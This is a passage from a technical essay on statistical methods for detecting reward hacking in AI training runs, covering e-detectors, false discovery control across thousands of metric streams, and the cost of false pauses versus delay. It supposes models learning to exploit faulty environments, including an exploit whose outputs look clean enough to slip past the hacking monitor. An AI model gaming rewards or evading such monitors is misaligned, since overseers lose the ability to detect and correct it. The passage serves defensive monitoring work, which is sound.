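The next table applies a bet of λ = 10 to the eight steps from the earlier example, in which hacking rises to 5% at step 4. The multiplier exceeds one when a step has at least 15 flags.

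| Step | Flags | Multiplier | E-process (one gambler) | E-detector (all gamblers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 24 | 1.36 | 1.46 | 5.59 |
| 5 | 21 | 1.24 | 1.81 | 8.18 |
| 6 | 26 | 1.44 | 2.60 | 13.2 |
| 7 | 19 | 1.16 | 3.03 | 16.5 |
| 8 | 23 | 1.32 | 3.99 | 23.0 |

Raising an alarm when the e-detector reaches a threshold *b* gives an average run length of at least *b* steps. By step 8, the likelihood-ratio methods have already raised alarms, but the e-detector is still far from its threshold of 5,000.

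The e-detector also limits the chance of an early false alarm. A guarantee on the average run length alone would allow a method that raises a false alarm at the first step half the time and at step 10,000 otherwise, since its average is about 5,000 steps. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that an e-detector with threshold *b* has at most a *t*/*b* chance of a false alarm by step *t*. The proof is the same as for Ville's inequality, except that the expected total is at most *t* instead of one. With a threshold of 5,000, a healthy 400-step run therefore has at most an 8% chance of a false alarm. A threshold of 8,000 reduces the limit to 5%.

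The lab could limit the chance of a false alarm over an unlimited time by giving later gamblers less money, so that the stakes add up to one. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give the gambler who starts at step *j* a stake of 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)). The total is an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies. But the gambler who starts at step 200 has only 1/40,200 of a unit and must multiply it by far more than an early gambler would to raise the alarm. For runs of known length, equal stakes avoid this penalty on late starters.

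### The cost of assuming less

Betting once per step is slow because the bet's multiplier cannot exceed the flagged share divided by 5.8%. A step with 9.0% flagged can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most 1.55, even if that share would be extremely unlikely in a healthy run. Betting on one task at a time can be faster because it allows 16 bets per step. The 5.8% ceiling must then hold for each task given the results of earlier tasks. It does if the lab draws the tasks independently and the model's average flagged share over possible tasks is at most 5.8%.

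The table shows the approximate delay in detecting a rise to 5% hacking with a threshold of 5,000. The delays for task-by-task betting assume a well-chosen bet.

| Method | Independent rollouts | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio with the correct distributions | 4 steps | 23 steps |
| One bet of λ = 10 per step | 32 steps | 38 steps |
| One bet per task | 5 steps | 25 steps |

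Betting task by task loses little speed, and the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the lab does not know the correlation. The best bet size does depend on the correlation, and is about 5 for independent rollouts and 1.3 for a correlation of 0.3. A lab that is unsure can average e-detectors with different bet sizes, because the average is also an e-detector. Shin and colleagues averaged 69 e-detectors in the basketball example. Using the highest one instead of the average would generally invalidate the guarantee.

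The delay also depends on how far hacking pushes the share above the ceiling. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) proves that a related method's expected delay falls as a harmful change becomes larger.

### What the lab still has to get right

The guarantee depends on the ceiling being correct. If the monitor's false positive rate drifts to 6.2%, as in the opening example, the null hypothesis is false. With one bet of λ = 10 per step and independent rollouts, the e-detector will raise an alarm after about 60 steps, even though hacking has not increased. The alarm is right to reject the null hypothesis, but the test covers the monitor's error rate as well as the model's behaviour.

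Raising the ceiling to 7.5% would prevent this alarm, but if the monitor kept its original error rates, the flagged share would then exceed the ceiling only when more than 3.1% of rollouts hacked. Below that level, no amount of data would reveal the hacking. A drop in the monitor's false positive rate also hides hacking. If the rate falls to 3%, about 3.4% of rollouts can hack before the flagged share passes 5.8%. The lab therefore needs to keep remeasuring the false positive rate on rollouts whose status it knows.

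The ceiling must also hold at each step given the past, not just on average. Suppose a healthy run alternates between long stretches of easy tasks, with 3.0% flagged, and hard tasks, with 8.6% flagged. The average is 5.8%, but with the single bet per step, a hard stretch would typically set off the alarm after about 30 steps. The lab could set the ceiling high enough for the hardest tasks or use a separate ceiling for each environment.

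As long as the condition holds, the lab can adapt the task mix to earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use this freedom to test AI systems against a fixed performance threshold. Their auditors choose each test case based on previous results and sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. "The past" includes any information used to choose the bets or decide when to stop. If staff use one metric to decide when to stop watching another, the ceiling must hold given the history of both.

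### Hacks the monitor does not flag

A ceiling limits the flagged share, which is only a proxy for hacking. Suppose the model finds a new exploit whose solutions look so clean that the monitor flags 1% of them, compared with 5% of honest rollouts. If half the rollouts use the exploit, the flagged share falls to 3%. The e-detector then accumulates less evidence of a problem than it would in an honest run, and waiting longer or lowering the threshold slightly would not help.

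A test for any change might detect the fall in flags or a sudden change in answer length. It would also respond to much ordinary learning, so its alarms better justify reading a sample of rollouts than pausing a run. If the sample shows what the new exploit looks like, the lab can build a monitor for it and set a ceiling on that monitor's flags.

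## Theory for many runs and many metrics

If each of 5,000 streams has an average run length of 5,000 steps, the fleet has about one false alarm per step. How far the lab should raise its thresholds depends on which errors it wants to limit.

### What a lab can promise

Suppose over a month the lab declares that 40 streams have changed for the worse, and it is wrong about two of them. Statisticians have several ways of counting such mistakes.

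The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false declaration. By this measure the month was a failure because it included at least one, however useful the other 38 declarations were. If a lab keeps the rate at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every stream on its list has really changed. This guarantee suits drastic responses such as rollbacks.

The per-family error rate is the expected number of false declarations. A lab that controls it can promise, for example, to pause no more than one healthy run per week on average. Halme and Koivunen point out that setting an average run length for each stream separately approximately controls this rate across the fleet.

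The false discovery rate is the expected share of declarations that are false. In the example month, that share was 5%. A lab that controls this rate can promise reviewers that most of the alarms they investigate will be real. There may still be many false alarms, since 20 false declarations out of 400 is also 5%.

If no stream has changed, every declaration is false, so the false share is 100% whenever the lab declares anything. The false discovery rate then equals the family-wise error rate.

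### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The standard corrections were designed for testing many hypotheses once. Each stream has a p-value, the probability that a healthy stream would look at least as bad.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error target by the number of streams. With 5,000 streams and a target of 5%, the lab declares a change in a stream only if its p-value is at most 0.00001. The expected number of false declarations is then at most 5,000 × 0.00001 = 0.05, so the chance of making even one is also at most 5%. This holds no matter how the streams depend on one another.

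The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (1995) controls the false discovery rate. Gandy and Lau (2012) describe its steps in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*. The procedure sorts the *N* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with *i* × *q*/*N*, where *q* is the target false discovery rate. It then finds the last rank at which the p-value is at or below its limit, and declares a change in every stream up to and including that rank.

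The table shows the five smallest p-values in an invented check of ten streams, with a target of 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Bonferroni declares a change in one stream and Benjamini-Hochberg in four. The stream at rank 2 is over its own limit, but Benjamini-Hochberg includes it because the stream at rank 4 is within its limit. A cut-off of 0.020 would produce at most 0.2 false declarations on average among ten streams, which is 5% of the four declared.

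The original guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. A version for e-values, e-Benjamini-Hochberg, works under any dependence. It flags the *r* streams with the largest e-values, where *r* is the largest number for which the *r*th largest e-value is at least *N*/(*q* × *r*).

### Reporting at the first alarm

A lab checks its streams at every step. Gandy and Lau adapted Benjamini-Hochberg to this repeated checking by running a CUSUM on each stream. At each step, they convert the CUSUM's height into a p-value, which is the probability that a healthy stream's CUSUM would be at least that high at that step. Their method controls the false discovery rate at any step chosen in advance, but it requires independent streams and a known distribution for each stream when healthy.

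But a lab that pauses runs in response to alarms doesn't choose the step in advance. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated Gandy and Lau's method on 100 healthy streams for 400 steps, with a target false discovery rate of 5%. The actual rate was close to 5% at steps 100, 200 and 400, but 91% at the first alarm. When half the streams changed at step 251, the rate at the first alarm was still 82%, mostly because that alarm usually came before the change.

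No choice of threshold fully solves this problem. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that any procedure with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of one. The proof takes three steps:

1. If the expected wait for a false alarm is finite, a healthy fleet will eventually have one with certainty.
2. Suppose the lab stops and reports at that moment. Nothing has changed, so every stream it names is a mistake.
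3. The false share of the report is therefore always 100%, and so is its expected value.

The family-wise error rate is also one, for the same reason. An average run length of ten million steps would delay the report without making it more accurate.

Fixed-time control is still useful for reviews at scheduled times, such as every hundredth step. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) provides it under much weaker assumptions than Gandy and Lau. The method divides each stream's Shiryaev-Roberts statistic by the number of steps so far to get an e-value, then applies e-Benjamini-Hochberg to these e-values. Streams may depend on each other and may join or leave as training runs start and end.

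The basic version is conservative. In a simulation with 100 active streams and a target false discovery rate of 10%, its actual rate never exceeded about 1.3%. A boosted version had a rate of up to 8% and roughly halved the total detection delay, but its guarantee assumes that the data are independent over time and positively dependent across streams.

Dividing by time also makes the threshold keep rising. With 5,000 streams and a 5% target, the threshold for a single stream is a Shiryaev-Roberts statistic of 1,000,000 at step 10 and 40,000,000 at step 400. Rising thresholds can make detection of late changes very slow, a drawback that Halme and Koivunen also describe in earlier methods.

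Gandy and Lau designed their charts for settings such as hospitals, which cannot shut down at every alarm, so each chart keeps running after an alarm and has a cap on how high it can rise. In their example, a stream was faulty from step 20 to step 60. The capped chart signalled from step 33 to step 66, while an uncapped one continued until step 86. A lab could use such a chart to see whether hacking had stopped after it removed a faulty environment from a run.

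### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas's own solution is to let the permitted error depend on how long the lab expects to watch. They define error over patience as the worst case of

(error when the lab stops) / (expected number of steps until it stops)

The error can be any of the three rates above. The worst case covers every possible set of onsets and every stopping rule with a finite expected duration. If error over patience is at most α, a lab that expects to stop within *B* steps has an error of at most α*B*. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 5% over 400 steps, it would set α to 0.05/400, or 1 in 8,000.

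They give two procedures, both of which start with an e-detector for each of the *K* streams. The simpler one, a Bonferroni correction with a common threshold, declares a change in any stream whose e-detector reaches *K*/β. The expected number of false declarations is then at most β times the expected number of steps.

The other applies e-Benjamini-Hochberg to the e-detectors. It declares the *r* streams with the highest values, where *r* is the largest number for which the *r*th value is at least *K*/(α*r*). This limits the false discovery rate to α times the expected number of steps. To see why, suppose the lab stops with *r* declared streams. Each false declaration adds 1/*r* to the false share, and its e-detector is at least *K*/(α*r*), so 1/*r* is at most α/*K* times that e-detector. Adding these up gives

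false share ≤ (α/*K*) × (sum of the e-detectors of unchanged streams)

There are at most *K* of those e-detectors, and each has an expected value of at most the expected number of steps. So the expected false share is at most α times the expected number of steps.

Neither proof requires the streams to be independent, but both require each e-detector to remain valid for someone who sees every stream. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give an extreme example in which one stream shows the next value of another. A detector that is valid for someone who watches only the second stream may not be valid for someone who watches both. A lab could create a similar problem by releasing a quick metric hours before a slower monitor finishes scoring the same rollouts.

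Each e-detector must also remain valid when other streams have changed. This condition is hard to meet within a training run because every stream comes from the same model. If hacking in one environment teaches the model to write longer answers everywhere, and the monitor flags long answers more often, the flagged share may exceed its ceiling even in environments where the model is not hacking.

### Error that grows with time

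With an α of 1 in 8,000, the false discovery rate can be as high as 5% after 400 steps and 50% after 4,000, and after 8,000 steps the guarantee no longer limits it. Dandapanthula and Ramdas acknowledge that this is weaker than ordinary error control. They argue that a finite average run length rules out ordinary control at every stopping time, and that a lab with a deadline can choose α to suit that deadline. The threshold stays constant, so the procedure remains as sensitive to late changes as to early ones.

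They also describe how a lab could avoid the growing error by replacing the e-detectors with e-processes. The false discovery rate then stays below 5% whenever the lab stops, and a healthy fleet has at least a 95% chance of never having a false alarm. However, detection is slower. With the declining stakes from the previous section, an onset at step 200 needs up to 40,200 times as much evidence. In the running example, where attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.3 and hacking at 5% adds about 0.38 nats of evidence per step, this adds about 28 steps of delay. Setting a 400-step deadline instead multiplies the threshold by 400, which adds 16 steps no matter when hacking begins. The deadline therefore adds less delay for any onset after about step 20.

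An intermediate option lets the permitted error grow with the square root of time. For the same α, this adds about nine steps to the delay for an onset at step 200, and more for later onsets.

Monitoring a fleet has no natural deadline, unlike monitoring a single training run. For continuous monitoring, a limit on how often false alarms occur is easier to interpret than a limit on the false discovery rate, because one false alarm per 1,000 steps means the same thing in the first month as in the tenth. The false discovery rate guarantee covers only the set of streams declared at the moment the lab stops, not a cumulative list of every stream declared over many months.

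### Thresholds for 5,000 streams

The hypothetical lab has 5,000 streams and wants no more than one false alarm per 1,000 steps across the fleet. The common threshold is

5,000 × 1,000 = 5,000,000

This is a thousand times the original threshold, but the delay depends on the threshold's logarithm, so it rises from about 23 steps (8.52/0.38) to about 41 (15.42/0.38). If the rollouts were independent, it would rise only from about 4 steps to 7.

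The next table gives approximate delays for several targets when hacking rises from 1% to 5% of rollouts and the correlation is 0.3. The delays assume that the lab uses the correct likelihood ratio.

| Target | Threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average run length of 5,000 steps for each stream | 5,000 | 23 steps |
| One false alarm per 1,000 steps across the fleet | 5,000,000 | 41 steps |
| At most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 400 steps | 40,000,000 | 47 steps |
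| False discovery rate of at most 5% within 400 steps, when ten streams qualify | 4,000,000 | 40 steps |

Protecting the whole fleet roughly doubles the detection delay, which seems reasonable for removing 999 of every 1,000 false alarms. The added delay is much longer for small changes. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% took about 325 steps at the original threshold. At a threshold of 5,000,000, it would take almost 600 steps, which is longer than the run.

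If ten streams have changed, e-Benjamini-Hochberg can lower the threshold tenfold. With α at 1 in 1,000, the threshold falls from 5,000,000 to 500,000 and the delay falls to about 35 steps. But this α allows a false discovery rate of 40% after 400 steps, so a lab that wants 5% needs the higher threshold in the table. All ten streams must also be at or above the lower threshold at the same time, and the slowest will usually take longer than average to reach it.

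The lower threshold mainly helps the lab identify the remaining changed streams after it has found the first few. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared e-Benjamini-Hochberg with the common threshold on 100 simulated streams, 50 of which shifted by half a standard deviation. They set a target error rate of 5% over 400 steps for both procedures. The first alarm came about 29 steps after the change with e-Benjamini-Hochberg and 30 with the common threshold. But e-Benjamini-Hochberg took 77 steps to identify 80% of the changed streams, compared with 112 for the common threshold.

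In healthy fleets, each procedure raised a false alarm in about 3% of simulations. Separate charts with thresholds of 8,000, which allowed for the 400 steps but not for the number of streams, raised one in 97%. Lee and colleagues' method identified 80% of the changed streams in 68 steps and raised a false alarm in 6% of healthy fleets, even though its guarantee does not cover reports at the first alarm.

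Real changes can also make false alarms more frequent under e-Benjamini-Hochberg. With α at 1 in 1,000 and ten changed streams, it guarantees an average of only 91 steps before the first false declaration, compared with 1,000 for the common threshold. If the lab keeps 100 streams with known hacking in the calculation, the threshold for every other stream can fall a hundredfold. The share of false declarations remains small because the lab keeps counting discoveries it has already made. Removing those streams would be better, but Dandapanthula and Ramdas have not extended their guarantee to streams that the lab removes after declaring them.

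### Alarms for the whole fleet

A lab can combine weak evidence from many streams to detect that something is wrong before it can tell which runs are responsible. In 2010 Yajun Mei proposed adding up the CUSUMs of all the streams and raising one alarm when the total crosses a threshold. This works well when many streams change, but when few do, chance variation in the healthy streams hides the signal.

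Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduce this noise by assuming that only a fraction *p* of the streams has changed. If *y* is the log-likelihood evidence for a change in one stream, that stream contributes

ln(1 − *p* + *p* × *e*ʸ)

to the total. With *p* at 1%, a stream with *y* = 2 contributes only 0.06, while one with *y* = 8 contributes 3.4. Weak evidence, which is usually noise, almost disappears. Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, adjusted the formula so that it gives little weight to evidence of changes too weak to detect reliably.

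Chan compared these approaches on 10,000 simulated streams of independent, normally distributed data. Some of the streams shifted by one standard deviation, all at the same time. The table shows the average delay in steps when the average run length for the whole fleet was about 5,000.

| Streams that changed | Highest single stream | Mei's sum | Chan's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7 | 246.5 | 37.7 |
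| 10 | 18.6 | 46.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Watching the highest single stream is best only when one stream has changed. When ten have changed, Chan's score is faster, and when 1,000 have changed, it detects the change immediately.

Hacking is unlikely to begin at the same step in every run. Mei's sum allows for this because each CUSUM estimates the onset separately. Chan also simulated staggered onsets in 100 streams, and the advantage over Mei's sum shrank to about one step.

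A fleet-wide alarm does not identify which runs to pause. Identifying a changed stream takes longer because evidence from the other streams cannot show that it has changed. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's comparison on 50 streams, 25 of which changed slightly, Mei's sum raised an alarm after 8 steps and e-Benjamini-Hochberg after 27. When only five streams changed, the delays were 37 and 44 steps. A fleet-wide alarm is a good reason to read samples from many runs, but a lab should wait for evidence about a particular run before pausing it.

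### Pooling the metrics of one run

A lab usually pauses a whole run, so it may not matter which of the run's 25 metrics has changed. In that case, the lab can average the 25 e-detectors into one. The average is also an e-detector, however strongly the metrics depend on each other. To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 steps across a fleet of 200 runs, the lab sets the threshold for each run's average at 200 × 1,000 = 200,000.

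If only one metric responds to hacking, its e-detector must reach about 25 × 200,000 = 5,000,000, the same threshold as when the lab tests each metric separately. If all 25 metrics respond equally, each e-detector needs to reach only 200,000, which takes about 32 steps instead of 41. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that the pooled alarm always sounds at least as early as testing each metric against the common threshold. The lab gives up only the guarantee about which metric changed, and it can still look at the individual charts.

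Multiplying the evidence from the 25 metrics would be much faster if they were independent, with an alarm after one or two steps. But the metrics describe the same rollouts, so much of their evidence is the same evidence counted repeatedly. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the 25 metrics would carry only

25 / (1 + 24 × 0.5) = 1.9

times as much information as one. The delay would then be about 17 steps, and only if the lab had modelled the correlations correctly.

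Xie and Siegmund's results suggest how many metrics must respond before pooling them detects a change faster than watching the highest one. In their simulation with 100 independent streams, the highest single stream was faster than their pooled score when one stream changed (25.5 steps against 31.6), but the pooled score was faster when three changed (14.2 against 18.1). A lab that does not know how many metrics hacking will affect could follow their suggestion to run two pooled scores at once, one that assumes a small fraction of streams will change and one that assumes a large fraction. With 400 streams, this cut the delay from 23.3 steps to 17.8 when a single stream changed, and also helped when 160 streams changed slightly.

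### Shared causes

Streams in different runs may change together because the runs share components. Dozens of runs may use the same environment with a faulty scoring rule. A new version of a monitor affects every run that uses it, even if no model has changed its behaviour.

Lee and colleagues include a simple model of shared causes, in which each measurement is the sum of a common factor and the stream's own noise. Their guarantee holds under this model, but false alarms would still cluster, so an average of one per 1,000 steps could mean 50 at once every 50,000 steps. The model also covers only temporary fluctuations in the common factor. A lasting shift changes what a healthy stream looks like, so the null hypothesis becomes false for every stream it affects.

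Suppose a monitor update raises the false positive rate from 5% to 8.2%. With 1% of rollouts hacking, the flagged share rises from 5.8% to 9.0%, the same as if hacking had risen to 5%. If 1,000 of the fleet's 5,000 streams use this monitor, most of them will raise an alarm after about 41 steps. With α at 1 in 1,000, e-Benjamini-Hochberg could then lower the threshold for the entire fleet from 5,000,000 to 5,000. The 4,000 streams that do not use the monitor would return to nearly one false alarm per step. The false discovery rate would still look low, because the procedure counts the 1,000 affected streams as correct discoveries even though the monitor update caused their change, not hacking.

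The lab can catch this much sooner by grouping streams by monitor version. If all 200 runs use the updated monitor, it scores 51,200 rollouts when each run advances one step. Even with a correlation of 0.3 within tasks, the flagged share across all runs has a standard deviation of about 0.24 percentage points, assuming the runs are otherwise independent. A rise of 3.2 points is therefore unmistakable after one step. Before suspecting any model, staff can then rerun the new monitor version on rollouts whose status they already know.

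Grouping runs by environment also helps detect shared loopholes. If 40 runs share an environment with a loophole, they may all learn to exploit it, but at different steps. The sum of their CUSUMs can trigger an alarm before the evidence in any one run is conclusive. Staff then also know which environment to examine, and they may be able to repair it without pausing all 40 runs.

Halme and Koivunen note that a test allowing for any combination of changed streams would need up to 2ᴷ CUSUMs for K streams. This is impossible for 5,000 streams, so the number of groups has to be limited. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) restricts the search to a class of subsets chosen from prior knowledge. The hypothetical lab could use one group for each of its 200 runs, 40 environments and three monitor versions, for a total of 243.

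The lab could split its allowed false alarms equally between groups and individual streams. This doubles the threshold for each stream and adds less than two steps to its delay. When a group alarm sounds, staff should first look for a shared cause and set the affected streams aside, so that a faulty monitor does not lower the threshold for the rest of the fleet.

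## Theory of costs: how rare false alarms should be

The target of one false alarm per 1,000 steps across the fleet was arbitrary. A lab can use statistics to turn any such target into a threshold, but to choose the target it needs to know roughly what a false alarm costs, what a step of undetected hacking costs, and how often hacking begins.

### The economic design of control charts

Manufacturers have worked on this problem since 1956, when Acheson Duncan published a cost model for Shewhart charts. Thomas Lorenzen and Lonnie Vance proposed a general version in 1986. Both models follow a production line through a repeating cycle in which the line runs normally, a fault develops at a random time, the chart raises an alarm, and staff find and repair the fault. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) lists the costs of production in the healthy and faulty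 states, searches after false alarms, locating and repairing real faults, and sampling. The expected cost of a cycle divided by its expected length gives the average cost per hour. The designer chooses the sample size, sampling interval and alarm limit that minimise this average.

Lorenzen and Vance's formula uses only a chart's average run lengths when the process is healthy and when it is faulty. These are not enough for a chart with memory, such as a CUSUM, because its detection delay also depends on how high the statistic was when the fault began. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi simulated charts based on moving averages and found that the formula's cost was wrong by up to 20%.

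An error of 20% is small compared with a lab's uncertainty about its own costs. The complexity of the cost models is a bigger obstacle. According to *A unified approach to the economic aspects of statistical quality control*, few practitioners have tried to optimise their charts, partly because the models are too difficult. But a lab that only needs to choose a threshold can drop most of the terms, such as the cost of repairing a real fault, which is the same at any threshold.

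### Shiryaev's two costs

Shiryaev's Bayesian formulation keeps only the costs of false alarms and delay. It minimises

P(false alarm) + *c* × (expected delay)

where *c* is the cost of one step of delay divided by the cost of a false alarm. If a healthy process has the same chance of changing at every step, the best possible method is Shiryaev's test, which raises the alarm when *p*, the probability that the change has already happened, crosses a fixed limit.

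*Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) makes this easier to see by rewriting the problem in terms of *p*, the probability, given the data so far, that harm is already accumulating. Stopping now has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, the chance that the alarm is false. Waiting has an expected cost of *c* × *p* per unit of time, because delay adds the cost *c* only if harm is already accumulating. Both costs depend on the past data only through *p*.

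When changes are rare, a limit on this probability, *p*, also sets a threshold for the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, *R*, because *p* is approximately *R*/(*R* + 1/*r*), where *r* is the chance of a change at each step. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013) derive the exact version in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*.

### A rule for the average run length

Suppose a false pause costs *F* and each step of undetected hacking costs *D*. Hacking begins with probability *r* at each step, and each step then supplies *I* nats of evidence. If the average run length is *L*, false pauses cost *F*/*L* per step. The detection delay is about ln(*L*)/*I* steps, so delays cost *rD* ln(*L*)/*I* per step. The total is

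cost per step = *F*/*L* + *rD* ln(*L*)/*I*

Raising *L* reduces the first term and increases the second. The minimum is where the derivative, −*F*/*L*² + *rD*/(*IL*), equals zero, which gives

*L* = *FI*/(*rD*)

*Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* (2018) derives the same threshold for the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic more rigorously. It proves that no method has a lower total cost in the limit where a step of delay has a very small cost compared with a false alarm.

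The hypothetical lab could use these figures, all of which are assumptions except the last, which is the information per step from the running example with correlated rollouts:

- A false pause costs $40,000.
- A step of undetected hacking costs $2,000.
- Hacking begins at 1 in 2,000 healthy steps, so about 18% of 400-step runs start to hack.
- Each step of hacking supplies 0.377 nats of evidence.

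The best average run length is then

40,000 × 0.377 × 2,000 / 2,000 ≈ 15,000 steps

for each run. Across 200 runs, that is a false pause about every 75 steps. The delay is about 26 steps. At this threshold the probability that the run is really hacking is about 88%, so roughly one pause in eight is false.

The 15,000 steps apply to a whole run, not to each of its 25 metrics. The lab could average the metrics' e-detectors and compare the average with a threshold of 15,000. If only one metric responds to hacking, this adds about nine steps to the delay. The extra delay is the same for any *L*, so it does not change the best value of *L*.

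By this calculation, the earlier target of one false alarm per 1,000 steps was about 13 times too strict. An error of that size is not serious, though. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in any of the costs shifts the delay by only ln(10)/0.377, or about 6 steps.

| Average run length | False pauses across the fleet | Delay | Cost per step for each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (ten times too low) | One every 7.5 steps | 19 steps | $46 |
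| 15,000 (best) | One every 75 steps | 26 steps | $28 |
| 150,000 (ten times too high) | One every 750 steps | 32 steps | $32 |

A threshold that is ten times too high raises the total cost by 13%, while one that is ten times too low raises it by 63%. A lab unsure of its costs should therefore lean towards a higher threshold, unless it suspects it has underestimated the harm from hacking.

Even at the best threshold, delay accounts for more than $25 of the $28 total, so better evidence would save more than any adjustment to the threshold. Doubling the information per step would cut the total to about $15. A more accurate monitor could do this cheaply, but doubling the number of tasks at every step could cost hundreds of dollars or more to save $13. Extra tasks are worth buying only when there is already some reason to suspect a run.

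The calculation assumes the run never ends. In a 400-step run, the chart will usually miss hacking that begins in the last 26 steps, so the lab also needs to test the finished model. *A general model for the optimal economic design of X¯ charts* adapts Duncan's approach to production runs of limited length.

### What a false pause costs

The $40,000 comes from a hypothetical run on 2,000 chips that cost $2 per hour each. Each step takes half an hour, so it costs $2,000.

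| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | 8 hours while staff investigate | $32,000 |
| Restart | 15 minutes | $1,000 |
| Staff time | 20 hours at $150 per hour | $3,000 |
| Lost schedule | The run finishes about 8 hours late | $4,000 |

There is plenty of published data on restarts because large runs stop so often for other reasons. According to *L4* (2025), Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips had 466 failures in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. Meta's own report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes few loss spikes and no interventions to correct divergence, so unstable training was not the problem. Smaller runs fail less often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips.

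Engineers have therefore worked to make restarts faster. *MoFa* (2025), a model of training time, uses average recovery times of 141 to 307 seconds, depending on the recovery method. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that restarting Meta's largest jobs took up to 10 minutes. Finding replacement hardware could take five minutes if the job had no spare chips waiting. Connecting 98,000 chips took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000, and the first step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. At that scale a chip failed every 18 minutes, so only 44% of the time went to useful training. They raised this to 80% by restarting only the affected part of the job while the rest continued.

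Restarting a reinforcement learning run is more complicated because the lab has to restart both the system that generates rollouts and the one that updates the model. Rollouts in progress may also be lost. In the system that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, a rollout interrupted by a hardware failure has to start again from the original prompt. In a planned pause, the lab can avoid this by waiting for the current step to finish. It can also avoid losing any training by saving the job's current state before stopping it, as in the system that *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes.

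Ten minutes of idle time on 2,000 chips costs less than $700, so the restart is a minor expense compared with the investigation. Faults with no obvious cause are a better comparison for the investigation. Salpekar and colleagues' records for a job on about 32,000 chips include 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silently corrupted data. Staff traced them to seven machines, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. If the imaginary run sat idle for a two-day investigation, the chips alone would cost $192,000. Using $200,000 for *F* would add about four steps to the best delay.

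If other work can use the chips during the pause, the lab avoids the $32,000 for idle chips and a false pause costs $8,000. The best average run length then falls to about 3,000 steps, and the lab detects hacking four steps sooner. But if the run is on the critical path to a product launch and a false pause costs $1 million, the best detection delay is about nine steps longer.

With the original figures, each run would have a false pause about once every 314 days of training. These pauses would leave it idle roughly 0.1% of the time, compared with the 3–5% that Meta's 32,000-chip job lost to failures. False pauses would therefore add little to the interruptions that labs already tolerate.

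The harm from staff losing trust in the alarms is harder to quantify. Manufacturers handle such concerns by adding a statistical requirement to the economic one. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) minimises both cost and detection delay but rejects any design whose average run length is below a fixed minimum. Similarly, if a lab judges that staff will stop taking pauses seriously when the fleet has more than one false pause per day, it could raise the threshold whenever the cost rule would allow more than that.

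### How saved copies limit the cost of delay

The $2,000 for a step of undetected hacking is the cost of running that step again. This figure applies if the lab can discard the hacked steps and resume from a copy of the model saved before the hacking began. Without such a copy, the lab might have to discard the whole run.

Suppose hacking begins around step 200 and the lab detects it 26 steps later. If the lab saved no copies, it would have to repeat about 226 steps for $452,000. If it saved a copy every 50 steps, the last clean copy would be from 25 steps before the hacking began, on average, so the lab would repeat about 51 steps for $102,000. With a copy every two steps, the cost would be about $54,000, almost all of it from the detection delay.

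Saving copies every two steps is practical. The Beam team did this in a large reinforcement learning run, so they could lose at most two steps of work when the training system failed. Copies also matter for ordinary failures. *PHOENIX* (2026) calculates that, with periodic copies, repeating the steps lost in each failure takes about 16.7 minutes in its example, which can be longer than the restart.

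Recovering from hacking requires older copies than recovering from a hardware failure. A crash is obvious at once, so the latest copy will do. Hacking may go unnoticed for 26 steps or more, and by then the latest 13 copies, saved every two steps, all contain some of it. The lab should keep copies going back well beyond the typical delay, and perhaps a few from much earlier in case the hacking rises slowly. The step after the CUSUM's last reset to zero estimates when the hacking began, which helps staff choose a copy. Going back another ten steps for safety costs $20,000. Staff also have to repair the faulty environment before they resume training, or the model is likely to learn the same hack again.

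With enough saved copies of the model, each step of delay adds the same cost, even if the hacking is rapidly getting worse, because discarding a badly corrupted model costs no more than discarding a slightly corrupted one. The total cannot exceed the cost of repeating the run, which is $800,000 for 400 steps. The constant cost per step and the limit on the total apply only to harm that stays inside the run.

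### A threshold for each response

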